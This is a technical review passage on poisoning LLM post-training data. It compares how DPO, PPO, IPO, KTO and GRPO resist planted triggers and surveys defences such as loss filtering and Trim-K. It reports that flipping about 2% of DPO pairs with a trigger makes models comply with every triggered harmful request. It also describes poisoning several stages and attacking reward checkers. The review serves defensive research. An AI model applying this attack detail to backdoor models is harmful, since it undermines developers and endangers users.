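*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when attackers poison more than one training stage. The experiments used Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models (1.7B, 4B and 8B). Supervised fine-tuning included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests, and DPO or PPO then trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. All the poison was random, and each stage made one pass over its data.

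The study offers the best evidence that DPO is easier to backdoor than PPO-based RLHF, even with random poison. When the attacker poisoned only the DPO data, a poison rate of 1.5% made the model comply with 92.8% of harmful requests containing the trigger, and a rate of 2% made it comply with all of them. Poisoning only the preference data for the reward model and PPO had almost no effect, even at a rate of 5%.

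The paper labels both results as coming from Qwen3 1.7B, but its text describes that model as entirely resistant even to a combined attack on PPO that the same set of results shows largely succeeding. The PPO result may therefore come from a different model. A separate experiment on Llama-3 8B avoids this confusion. With 1% of the DPO pairs poisoned, the trigger lowered the average score from a clean reward model from 1.14 to −5.23. With 3% poisoned for the reward model and PPO, the trigger made almost no difference. (In both runs, another attacker had poisoned 1% of the refusal examples with a different trigger.)

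Some of the gap could come from differences in the training settings, though. Beta was 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for PPO, and the higher value held the PPO model closer to the reference model. DPO updated all of the model's parameters, while PPO trained only a small set of added ones, using LoRA. The team raised PPO's learning rate to compensate for LoRA but didn't correct for the difference in beta.

#### Why PPO needs help from an earlier stage

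When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both the refusal examples and the preference data, attacks on PPO began to work on the larger models. In the main experiment, the attacker changed 2% of the refusal examples (90 of them) and 5% of the preference pairs. Neither change was enough alone. When the preference data were clean, both PPO and DPO almost eliminated the backdoor from supervised fine-tuning, but a poisoned reward model could restore it. The team calls this the "single-attacker illusion" because testing each stage separately would make both attacks look harmless.

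This fits the idea that PPO can reinforce harmful answers only after the model generates them. Poisoned refusal examples teach the model to write some harmful answers when the trigger is present, and the poisoned reward model then gives those answers high scores.

The 5% threshold may also depend on poisoning the supervised fine-tuning data, as Rando and Tramèr did. They state that the attack also works when that data is clean, but Sanderson and colleagues found almost no effect at 5% in that case. The 4,500 refusal examples may explain the difference, since a model trained on more refusals would write fewer harmful answers for PPO to reinforce.

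Attacks on DPO also work better when an earlier training stage is poisoned, though they don't require it. Changing 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs raised compliance to 100%, compared with 92.8% for changing 1.5% of the preference pairs alone. The team treats these as equal budgets, but the refusal set is much smaller than the preference dataset, so the combined attack needed only about 450 corrupted examples, while the attack on DPO alone needed about 640.

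Some developers use DPO and then PPO. In tests of this sequence, a clean DPO stage largely removed a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning, and a poisoned reward model could no longer bring it back. A backdoor planted during DPO survived PPO, but the reward model was poisoned in every version of this test, so it isn't clear whether clean PPO would have removed it.

### What a fair comparison would look like

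A fair experiment would start DPO and PPO from the same model, fine-tuned with supervision on clean data, and give both the same poisoned preference pairs. It would cover poison rates from about 0.5% to 8%, because the two methods may differ most at rates where the poison works on only one of them. The researchers would adjust beta until clean training moved both models equally far from the reference model, and repeat each run several times.

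An experiment comparing DPO with PPO-based RLHF would need to test random and selected poison separately. For selected poison, using pairs chosen for their effect on DPO in both tests could underestimate PPO's vulnerability. The pairs should instead be selected separately for each method, based on their influence on its final model. A second version of the experiment could also poison supervised fine-tuning, to measure how much this increases each method's vulnerability.

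Testing a third training method would help explain any difference between DPO and PPO. The researchers could train a reward model on the poisoned pairs, use it to relabel the original answers, and then run DPO on the new labels. Like PPO, this method has two stages, but it doesn't train the language model on its own answers. If it resisted selected poison as well as PPO did, Pathmanathan and colleagues' explanation would probably be right. If it were as easy to poison as ordinary DPO, PPO's protection would more likely come from training on the model's own answers. Online versions of DPO might then share some of that protection, because they also train on the model's own answers.

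## Do other preference learning algorithms resist poisoned data better?

Replacing DPO's loss with another seems to make only a modest difference. When Fu and colleagues ran the same attack on five direct methods in PoisonBench, IPO cut the attack's average success by about a quarter compared with DPO. But the poisoned IPO model also changed the most when no trigger was present. Some newer losses work better than DPO's when labels are flipped at random, but random flips are an easier problem than flips chosen by an attacker. Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards avoids poisoned preference labels because it doesn't use preference labels, but it only suits tasks whose answers a program can check.

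### Five alternatives to the DPO loss

DPO's loss depends on how far training has moved the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Call this the gap:

$$h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The margin $m$ is beta times the gap, and the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$. In the earlier example, the chosen answer's log-probability rose by 2 and the rejected answer's fell by 3, so the gap was 5.

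IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) aims for a fixed gap:

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The setting $\tau$ plays the role of beta. At 0.1 the target is a gap of 5, so the worked pair would have a loss of zero, and widening the gap further would raise the loss. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes this as a fix for DPO's tendency to overfit when every label agrees.

SLiC-HF (Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback) also stops widening the gap at a set point, but it compares the two answers' probabilities without a reference model. If $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected one's, the loss is

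$$\max(0,\; \delta - \Delta) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The first part is zero once the chosen answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by at least $\delta$. The second part trains the model to write the chosen answer, as supervised fine-tuning would.

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) drops the reference model too, which saves memory, and divides each log-probability by the answer's length so that long answers gain no advantage. With $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the resulting per-token averages of the chosen and rejected answers, the loss is

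$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l) - \gamma\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ asks the chosen answer to win by a clear amount instead of just edging ahead.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) learns from single answers rated good or bad, so developers don't need matched pairs. Its loss for one answer is

$$\lambda_y\Big(1 - \sigma\big(\pm\beta\,(r - z_0)\big)\Big)$$

with a plus sign for a good rating and a minus sign for a bad one. Here $r$ is the answer's log ratio, $z_0$ is a reference point that tracks how far the whole model has moved, and $\lambda_y$ sets how much each kind of rating counts. The idea comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SeaPO*, write the loss with prospect theory's original power curve, where the version above has a sigmoid.

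rDPO (robust DPO) corrects for a known share $\varepsilon$ of randomly flipped labels. With $\ell(m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss, it is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

The subtracted term is the loss the pair would have with its labels swapped. If the flips really are random and $\varepsilon$ is right, the average of this loss over the noisy data equals the average DPO loss over the clean data. (Fu and colleagues print the second coefficient without its $\varepsilon$, probably by mistake.)

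### How hard a contradicted label pulls

Suppose an attacker flips one label, but the honest data teach the model to prefer the better answer anyway. The flipped pair keeps pulling the other way, and the slope of the loss determines how hard. The figures below are derived from the formulas, not measured in an experiment. They give each loss's pull as a multiple of its pull at a gap of zero, where training starts:

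| Loss | Gap of 10 against the label | Gap of 50 against | Gap of 100 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| rDPO | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| SimPO | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| SLiC-HF | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| IPO | 3 | 11 | 21 |
| KTO | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

(Beta, $\tau$ and $\varepsilon$ are 0.1, except that SimPO has a beta of 2 and a $\gamma$ of 1. Both answers have 40 tokens and start out equally likely. For KTO, each answer accounts for half of the gap and $z_0$ is zero.)

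DPO's pull levels off at twice its starting value. SimPO's also levels off, SLiC-HF's stays constant, IPO's grows in proportion to the distance from its target, and KTO's falls almost to zero. The rDPO row is slightly misleading because rDPO starts with a stronger pull than DPO. Its limit is 1.125 times DPO's in absolute terms, so rDPO gives a contradicted label more pull than DPO does. rDPO relies on the honest pairs, whose pull it also strengthens, to outweigh the flipped ones on average.

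Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, reach the same ranking through a more formal analysis. They calculate how far a small share of flipped labels moves the trained parameters. This influence has an upper limit for DPO and rDPO but not for IPO. They then set a stronger requirement, which statisticians call redescending, that a label's influence should fall to zero as the model becomes more confident that the label is wrong. None of the five losses they analyse has this property.

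Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, gets this property by multiplying a flipped pair's influence by $\sigma(m)^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant unrelated to SimPO's. With $\gamma$ at 1 and a margin of −5, the multiplier is 0.007. They claim that no existing alignment method is redescending, but the five losses don't include KTO, whose pull also fades to zero according to its formula. (With the power curve that Rao and colleagues use, it fades much more slowly.)

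In theory, KTO looks like the best of the older losses at ignoring a flipped label, but it will also ignore correct labels on questions where the model is confidently wrong. It also helps only if something in the model or the other data contradicts the flipped label. At the start of training every gap is zero, so a poisoned label affects the model as much as a correct one. In the user-feedback attack described earlier, KTO readily learned false claims about an animal that doesn't exist, probably because nothing in the model or the data contradicted them.

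### Does IPO limit the influence of a bad label?

Developers often hear that IPO resists poisoned data better than DPO, which is true in one situation but not in another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), for instance, describes a mislabelled pair as having "bounded influence" under IPO. This appears to contradict both the table and the theorem.

It holds when all the labels concern the same comparison. Suppose 99 of 100 labellers prefer the six-minute egg answer. IPO's gap settles at 4.9, the weighted average of its two targets, +5 and −5, while DPO's settles at 46. If an attacker flips one more label, IPO's gap falls to 4.8 and DPO's falls to 39. Each flip moves IPO's gap by 0.1 whatever the split, but it can move DPO's much further when the labels are nearly unanimous. The attacker needs the same number of flips to reverse the preference under either loss, because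 both follow the majority.

The claim fails when other pairs have pushed the gap far beyond IPO's target. This can happen in a real network because all pairs share the same parameters, and a small change to every token adds up to a large gap in long answers. If honest data have moved the gap to 50 in favour of the better answer, a flipped label pulls 11 times as hard as it did at the start, whereas under DPO it pulls twice as hard. Squared losses usually have this weakness, because one distant outlier can outweigh many ordinary points.

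How much this matters depends on how close IPO keeps the gaps to its target. If the clean pairs hold them at about 5, a flipped pair has only twice the influence it had at the start of training, which is also the limit under DPO. The unbounded influence in the theorem is a worst case that an IPO run might never approach if it keeps the gaps near the target.

IPO has a clearer advantage against backdoors. DPO can keep strengthening a backdoor for as long as training lasts, while IPO stops at a target set by $\tau$. With $\tau$ at 0.1, reaching that target still multiplies the odds of the attacker's answer over the other answer by about 150. With $\tau$ at 0.01, the target would be ten times as large on a log scale. The protection therefore depends on $\tau$, which developers choose for other reasons.

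### The PoisonBench comparison

Fu and colleagues tested five of these losses on Llama-2-7b, using flipped HH-RLHF pairs with a trigger. One attack was meant to make the model less helpful when the trigger appeared, and another to make it less harmless. As in the rest of PoisonBench, attack success is how many points the poisoned model scores below the clean model when the trigger is present. The stealth score is 100 minus the difference in points between the two models when the trigger is absent.

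| Loss | Average attack success | Average stealth score | Helpfulness lost with the trigger | Change in helpfulness without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.96 | 93.50 | 37.20 | 12.32 |
| rDPO | 28.59 | 95.09 | 37.74 | 8.93 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.43 | 95.36 | 37.31 | 9.04 |
| SimPO | 27.56 | 95.66 | 32.92 | 8.54 |
| IPO | 22.69 | 88.39 | 29.53 | 21.36 |

Average attack success for DPO, rDPO, SLiC-HF and SimPO differs by at most 2.4 points, which is too little to rank them based on one model. IPO's average is 7.3 points lower than DPO's. Fu and colleagues suggest this is partly because IPO overfits less, which is consistent with its fixed target gap.

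However, the last column makes IPO look less secure. Its helpfulness score changed by 21 points even without the trigger, compared with 12 for DPO. The stealth score doesn't show whether the change was a rise or a fall, but a fall is much more likely after training on flipped helpfulness labels. If it fell, the trigger accounts for only about 8 of the 30 points that IPO lost, compared with about 25 of DPO's 37. IPO's backdoor would then be weak mainly because the damage had spread to ordinary prompts. That would be worse for users, although a developer would be more likely to notice it in testing.

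IPO may also resist poison partly because the model tends to learn less from all its data, clean or poisoned. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained four models with many losses on data without added flips. On Llama 3 8B, IPO raised the average win rate on chat benchmarks from 26.6 to 35.2, while DPO raised it to 40.7. IPO also scored lower than DPO on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, and the two tied on Mistral. Raising beta in DPO also tends to reduce how much the model learns, so a fair test of IPO would compare it with a DPO model that had learned as much from clean pairs.

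rDPO made little difference to the attack's success. Its average attack success was 1.4 points lower than DPO's, with a rate 3.3 points lower on harmlessness and half a point higher on helpfulness. These figures contradict Fu and colleagues' statement that rDPO shows greater vulnerability despite its design. The small difference isn't surprising, because rDPO's correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. In this attack, all the labels on triggered prompts were wrong, and the attacker left the rest unchanged.

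This comparison covers one model and leaves out KTO and PPO. Fu and colleagues don't give the poison rate used, and their list of training settings omits the values of beta, $\tau$, $\varepsilon$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$. A target gap or a low beta can change how much a model learns from poisoned data, so different settings might have produced a different ranking of the algorithms.

### How the losses cope with random flips

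Most research on robust losses studies honest mistakes, which experimenters imitate by flipping labels at random. Sun and colleagues did this with SimPO and three modified versions on Mistral 7B. The scores are average win rates on two chat benchmarks:

| Loss | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | Points lost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 26.9 | 24.9 | 23.1 | 3.8 |
| rSimPO | 27.1 | 25.9 | 24.1 | 3.0 |
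| β-SimPO | 27.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 | 3.3 |
| γ-SimPO | 29.0 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 4.3 |

γ-SimPO is their own method, which gives each pair its own target margin. They conclude that it handles flipped data better, since it has the highest score at both flip rates. But it also had the highest score without added flips, and it lost more points to the noise than any other version. Its lead over ordinary SimPO shrank from 2.1 points to 1.6. This suggests that γ-SimPO is a better loss in general and not an especially noise-resistant one. All these differences are small, given that the standard error on one of the benchmarks is well over a point.

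Names cause some confusion here. Sun and colleagues use "rDPO" for a loss that adds the swapped-label term instead of subtracting it:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

Other papers call this conservative DPO, or label smoothing. Unlike the rDPO that PoisonBench describes, it has a finite target for the margin. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, it stops widening the margin at 2.2 even when every label agrees, while rDPO never stops widening it. The rSimPO row above therefore tests label smoothing and can't be evidence for or against rDPO. Sun and colleagues did not include IPO or KTO in their test with flipped labels.

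Random noise does surprisingly little harm in these results. The Mistral model scored 16.8 before preference training. With a fifth of the labels wrong, ordinary SimPO still improved that score about 60% as much as it did with the original data.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proposes a loss that can ignore or reverse individual labels. RW-DPO gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 1, training uses the label as given. At 0.5 it ignores the pair, and at 0 it swaps the chosen and rejected answers. The method first trains an ordinary DPO model, then lowers the weights of pairs whose labels that model strongly contradicts, retrains with the new weights, and repeats. A penalty on low weights keeps most of them at exactly 1.

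They fine-tuned a language model on data with 10–30% of the labels flipped. DPO's win rate fell steadily as the share of flipped labels rose, but RW-DPO's did not. RW-DPO also beat DPO trained on the data without added flips, so undoing those flips can't fully explain its success. It may also have corrected mistakes already in the data. Fujisawa and colleagues cite reports that more than a quarter of the feedback in HH-RLHF is inconsistent.

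### Why resisting noise is different from resisting an attacker

Random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. In the example with 100 labels on the egg pair, 62 favour the six-minute answer. Flipping 10% of the labels at random changes the split to about 60–40, because labels flip in both directions. DPO then predicts that about 60 labellers in 100 prefer the six-minute answer. rDPO with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 corrects for the flips and recovers the original 62.

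An attacker flips labels on one side only. Reversing 24 of the 62 majority labels changes the split to 38–62. DPO now predicts that 38 labellers in 100 prefer the six-minute answer, and rDPO predicts 35, which is further from the original 62. rDPO assumes that noise has narrowed the split, so it widens the lead of whichever side is ahead, which helps an attacker who has put the wrong side ahead. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.24, the true share of flipped labels, would make the prediction even worse, at 27.

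A trigger is an extreme case of this. Fujisawa and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the labels are wrong, and a backdoor attack that flips 2% of a dataset satisfies that assumption. But all the labels may be wrong among the prompts that contain the trigger. A loss that uses the other labels to learn which ones to doubt would then have no correct labels for those prompts, and could rely only on whatever carries over from prompts without the trigger.

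RW-DPO could fail for this reason. Its theory allows an attacker to flip any pairs, but assumes that the first DPO fit points in the right direction. If that first model has learned the backdoor, it will rank the poisoned pairs as they are labeled, so they will keep their full weight of 1. γ-SimPO might even strengthen a backdoor, because it sets larger target margins for pairs that the model already ranks confidently. These predictions are based on how the methods work, and an experiment with triggered pairs could prove them wrong.

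In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, flipping 2% of the DPO pairs and adding a trigger made the model comply with every harmful request that contained the trigger. In the Mistral experiment, randomly flipping 20% of the pairs lowered SimPO's score by less than 4 points. The two experiments used different losses and measured different things, but they show that a method's score under random noise is a poor guide to what a small, coordinated attack could do.

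#### Flips that nobody can recover

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every method. Suppose somebody knows the true preference between two answers exactly and sees a single label. They must decide whether that label is honest or flipped, and before seeing it they consider both equally likely. If the true margin is $d$, even the best possible guess will be wrong with probability

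$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|d|}}$$

At a margin of 5, this is 0.7%. At a margin of 0.5, as in the worked pair, it is 38%, close to the 50% of a coin toss, because 38 in 100 honest labellers would have given the "wrong" label anyway.

Recovering every flip in a dataset takes much larger margins. The theorem requires every margin to be a little above the natural logarithm of the number of pairs. HH-RLHF has about 160,000 pairs, so the margins would have to exceed 12. At that level, only about one honest labeller in 160,000 would disagree with the majority, and people's preferences about chatbot answers are rarely that clear.

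An attacker can choose pairs of responses that are close in overall quality and flip their labels so that every flip favours the same outcome, as Fu and colleagues did with UltraFeedback. A method that looks for labels contradicting a strong overall preference would detect few of these flips.

When an attack has no trigger, RW-DPO, Hölder-DPO and KTO should be best at discounting flips of the pairs with the largest margins, which Pathmanathan and colleagues targeted. Robust losses might therefore force an attacker to use less damaging pairs or add a trigger, though this still needs testing.

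### Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards

A developer can remove preference labels from a training stage by letting a program decide which answers are right. The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, the current model writes a group of answers, and a rule scores each one. GRPO then compares each score with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

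Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the model writes eight responses, two of which give the correct answer, 408. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the prompt.

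Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their poisoning experiments because it uses no outside preference labels that an attacker could flip. The model generates the answers and a rule scores them. They call GRPO "essentially robust" to poisoned preference data by construction. This is a strong argument, but it is based on GRPO's design, not on experimental results.

The protection comes from the checkable reward, not from GRPO itself. If developers use GRPO with a reward model trained on preference pairs, flipped labels can affect training again. PPO with checkable rewards, which the Tülu 3 team used, has the same protection.

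#### What an attacker could still reach

The tasks and their answer keys often come from outside. Suppose an attacker changes the key for 17 × 24 to 418. The model then earns a reward only if it writes 418. If it never does, every answer scores zero and the corrupted task only wastes computation. The wrong key is more dangerous if the model sometimes makes the mistake the attacker wants. It is still a less direct attack than a poisoned DPO pair, which already contains the attacker's answer.

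The checker may be a better target. Programs that test code usually run it and compare its output with the expected output. Code with a security flaw can pass such a test and earn the same reward as safe code. An attacker who writes the tests could make the safe version fail, or give extra reward when a certain pattern appears in the prompt. A checker scores every answer to every task it covers, so one corrupted checker could do more damage than many corrupted tasks.

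Reinforcement learning is also vulnerable when answers are generated on untrusted computers. Some projects spread this work across other people's machines. Sanderson and colleagues note that Blagoev and colleagues showed in 2025 that GRPO can be poisoned in this decentralised setting if some of the machines are malicious. The attacker can then submit text that the model would never have generated, which removes the main obstacle to poisoning reinforcement learning. This risk doesn't arise when a developer generates all the answers on trusted machines.

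#### Goals without a checkable reward

Many of the qualities developers want in a chatbot can't be checked against a list of correct answers. A program can check that an answer to the egg question contains a time in minutes, but not that a beginner would find it clear. There is also no simple rule for whether a summary keeps the important points, whether advice suits the person asking, whether a story is good, or whether the tone is right for bad news. A program can check honesty only partly, because it can compare a date with a record but can't easily tell whether the model expressed the right amount of doubt.

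Safety is the most important gap in what checkable rewards cover. A rule can count refusals, but a model that refuses everything is useless. Deciding which requests to refuse, and how much to help with borderline ones, takes judgement. Most of the backdoor attacks on DPO and PPO described so far aimed to make a model comply with harmful requests, and checkable rewards help least with preventing that.

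For these goals, developers go back to human labellers, AI judges or reward models. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use DPO before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so the DPO pairs are still just as exposed to poisoning. Later training on mathematics and code may not undo what the model learned from those pairs, because its prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger and the training is unlikely to reward refusals. Mellum 2 has no preference stage and therefore no preference pairs to poison, but an attacker could still corrupt its supervised fine-tuning examples.

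## Which defences work, and at what cost?

Developers can filter out poisoned pairs, use a loss that limits the harm they do, retrain the model on clean data, or stop attackers from reaching the data. Filters have missed most poisoned pairs in tests. Some robust losses work well against randomly flipped preference labels but can make a targeted attack several times worse. Keeping attackers away from prompts and labels looks more promising, although the case for it rests more on reasoning than on experiments.

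### Finding the bad pairs

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested four filters on models trained with 5% of the pairs poisoned. Each filter looks for unusual pairs by examining a model during or after training on the suspect data, so the developer has to do some extra training before the final training run.

The first filter, a spectral one, takes the list of numbers that a model's last layer produces for each example. It finds the direction in which these lists vary most and removes the examples furthest along it. This works on image classifiers because a trigger, such as a sticker in the corner of a photo, is a very strong clue to the label the attacker wants. The last layers amplify this clue until the poisoned images separate from the clean ones. In Mistral 7B, the poisoned pairs did not separate in either of the last two layers, so the filter failed.

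Another method from image classification groups examples by their gradients and drops the small, isolated groups. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the groups made up mostly of poisoned pairs had only one to five pairs each, so removing them would hardly have weakened the attack.

Both failures probably occur because a language model's last layer predicts the next word in all kinds of answers, so the trigger is only one influence among many. An image classifier's last layer chooses between just a few labels, so a trigger that decides the label can dominate it. Flipping a preference label also leaves the text of both answers unchanged, so a poisoned pair reads like a clean one apart from the trigger.

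The third filter removed the 10% of pairs with the highest loss, on the theory that a few wrong labels will contradict what the model has learned from the rest. It missed most of the poisoned pairs, regardless of how the attacker had chosen them. By the end of training, a backdoored model has learned to treat prompts with the trigger differently, so it fits the poisoned pairs well. A poisoned pair with a margin of 5 has a loss of 0.007, while a correctly labelled near-tie with a margin of zero has a loss of 0.693, so the filter mostly removes correctly labelled near-ties.

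Removing the pairs with the lowest loss worked better. It caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs when the attacker had selected them by margin, but missed most of them when the attacker had selected them at random or by gradient direction. The answers in large-margin pairs tend to differ clearly, which probably makes these pairs easy to fit whichever answer is labelled as preferred.

Removing 60% of the poisoned pairs may not be enough. If the filter removed 10% of the data, it would discard about 1,280 of the 2,130 poisoned pairs, along with 2,980 honest ones. The other 850 poisoned pairs would still make up 2.2% of the remaining data, and selected poison had a strong effect on Mistral at only 1%. An attacker who expected this filter could also switch to random pairs and poison more of them.

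### Losses that trust some labels less

A developer who can't find the bad pairs can still try to limit their influence. Dr. DPO, a 2024 method whose name refers to distributional robustness, replaces the average DPO loss with

$$-\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-\ell/\beta')\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss of a pair and $\beta'$ is a separate setting. This multiplies each pair's update by a factor proportional to $\exp(-\ell/\beta')$. With $\beta'$ at 1, the factor is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. In the worked pair from earlier, that probability is 0.62 for the honest label and 0.38 for the flipped one. At a margin of 5, it is 0.993 for the honest label and 0.007 for the flipped one, so the flip has almost no influence.

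Dr. DPO therefore assumes that the labels a model contradicts most strongly are the wrong ones. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested it on two kinds of error. They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF after flipping labels either at random or according to the length of the answers, which created a bias toward shorter ones. They also tested their own method, GAPO. The figures show how often each model ranked the answers in test pairs correctly:

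| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr. DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

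Dr. DPO beat DPO at every rate of random flips. It also did much better than DPO when 10% of the labels were flipped by length, but from 20% on it did worse than DPO and its rankings were worse than chance. A plausible explanation is that at those rates the model learned to prefer short answers, so the correctly labelled pairs with longer chosen answers had the highest losses, and Dr. DPO ignored them instead of the flipped pairs.

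On Mistral 7B with 20% random flips, Dr. DPO had a higher win rate than SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for answer length (27.4% compared with 25.1%), but a lower one without the correction (23.3% compared with 24.6%).

At each step, GAPO temporarily moves the model's parameters a small distance in the direction that most reduces the current batch's average margin. It then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fell most, rather than weighting pairs by their loss. Cho and colleagues describe it as the strongest method under length-based flips, although it only tied with DPO when 40% of the labels were flipped.

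GAPO's weights are a weak guide to which labels are wrong. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, only 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had flipped labels. GAPO takes about twice as long per training step as SimPO. The extra time may still be worthwhile, since GAPO beat SimPO on clean data in each of three repeated runs.

#### DPO-PRO

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that the prompts and answers are sound and that only the preferences are uncertain. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs an estimate $q$ of how likely a judge is to prefer the first answer. It then trains on a less favourable value,

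$$\hat p = q \pm \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$$

kept between 0 and 1. The sign is always the one that goes against the model's current preference, and $\rho$ sets how large an error in $q$ the method guards against.

Suppose 62 of 100 labellers prefer the six-minute egg answer and $\rho$ is 0.04. Once the model also prefers that answer, DPO-PRO lowers the target from 62% to 52%. With $\rho$ at 0.1, the target would fall below 50%, and the model would settle on no preference. If 99 labellers had agreed, a $\rho$ of 0.04 would lower the target only to 97%. The model therefore learns less from close votes, including honest ones, which is the method's main drawback. The extra computation is negligible.

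Ordinary preference data has one label per pair, so $q$ is either 0 or 1. The square root is then zero, and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers who still want protection replace 1 with a slightly lower number. Otherwise, $q$ has to come from several votes, a reward model or an AI judge. Asking the same AI judge repeatedly won't help if an attacker controls it, because it can give the same wrong answer every time.

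Kim and colleagues report that DPO-PRO coped better with noise than DPO and earlier robust versions of it. In their benchmark tests, they added noise by moving every preference toward its opposite by the same proportion; at 20%, for example, a 90% preference becomes 74%. This resembles careless labelling more than an attack, because it weakens preferences without favouring any particular outcome.

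### Dropping the pairs that could do most harm

Trim-K, from the later paper by Yang and colleagues, removes the $K$ pairs whose flips would shift the gradient furthest and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. The developer chooses $K$, which should be at least as large as the number of labels the attacker flipped. Trim-K can rank the pairs without guessing which labels those are, because the length of a pair's shift is the same whether or not its label has been flipped.

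Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. The pair ranked $r$ by the length of its shift gets a weight of

$$e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$$

if it is among the top $K$, and a weight of 1 otherwise. In the main experiments, $K$ was 48,000 and $\tau$ was 20,000, which gave the top-ranked pair a weight of 0.09. A lower $\tau$ brings the method closer to Trim-K, and a higher one brings it closer to DPO.

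Yang and colleagues split the resulting gradient error into the clean information that the defence throws away and the effect of any flipped pairs that remain.

A small example shows how the two parts trade off. Suppose there are ten pairs whose shifts have lengths of 1.8, 1.5, 0.6, 0.5 and six times 0.4, all in the same direction. At the start of training, an honest pair pulls toward the better answer with half the length of its shift, and a flipped pair pulls the other way just as hard. The average pull toward the better answers is then:

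| Pairs the attacker flips | DPO | Trim-K with K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| The two longest (1.8 and 1.5) | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| The next two (0.6 and 0.5) | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Trimming removes about a third of the pull when there is no attack. It defeats an attack that flips the two most influential pairs, but makes the result worse if the attack flips the next two. Trim-K's worst result is still better than DPO's in this example.

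That advantage isn't guaranteed. In this example, the paper's simplest formula limits the total error under Trim-K to 0.60, while no two flips can cause an error above 0.33 in plain DPO. The formula always gives Trim-K the higher limit because it allows for both the removal of the top $K$ pairs and any surviving flips. Trim-K can therefore beat DPO only when removing those pairs does less harm than the formula allows for. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't rank the methods.

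#### How well it worked

Yang and colleagues tested the defences on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences. They flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. They also tried adding a penalty for moving away from the reference model's weights. The figures measure how far each policy ended up from one trained with DPO on clean data, so lower is better:

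| Method | Random flips | Longest shifts flipped | Targeted attack (BMP-A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
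| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped the pairs with the longest shifts, but these were exactly the pairs it removed. Against the targeted attack, which also considers direction, it did worse than DPO. Adding the penalty to Trim-K helped a lot, but most of the gain came from the penalty, which alone reduced DPO's error from 0.289 to 0.130. Trimming then reduced it only to 0.118.

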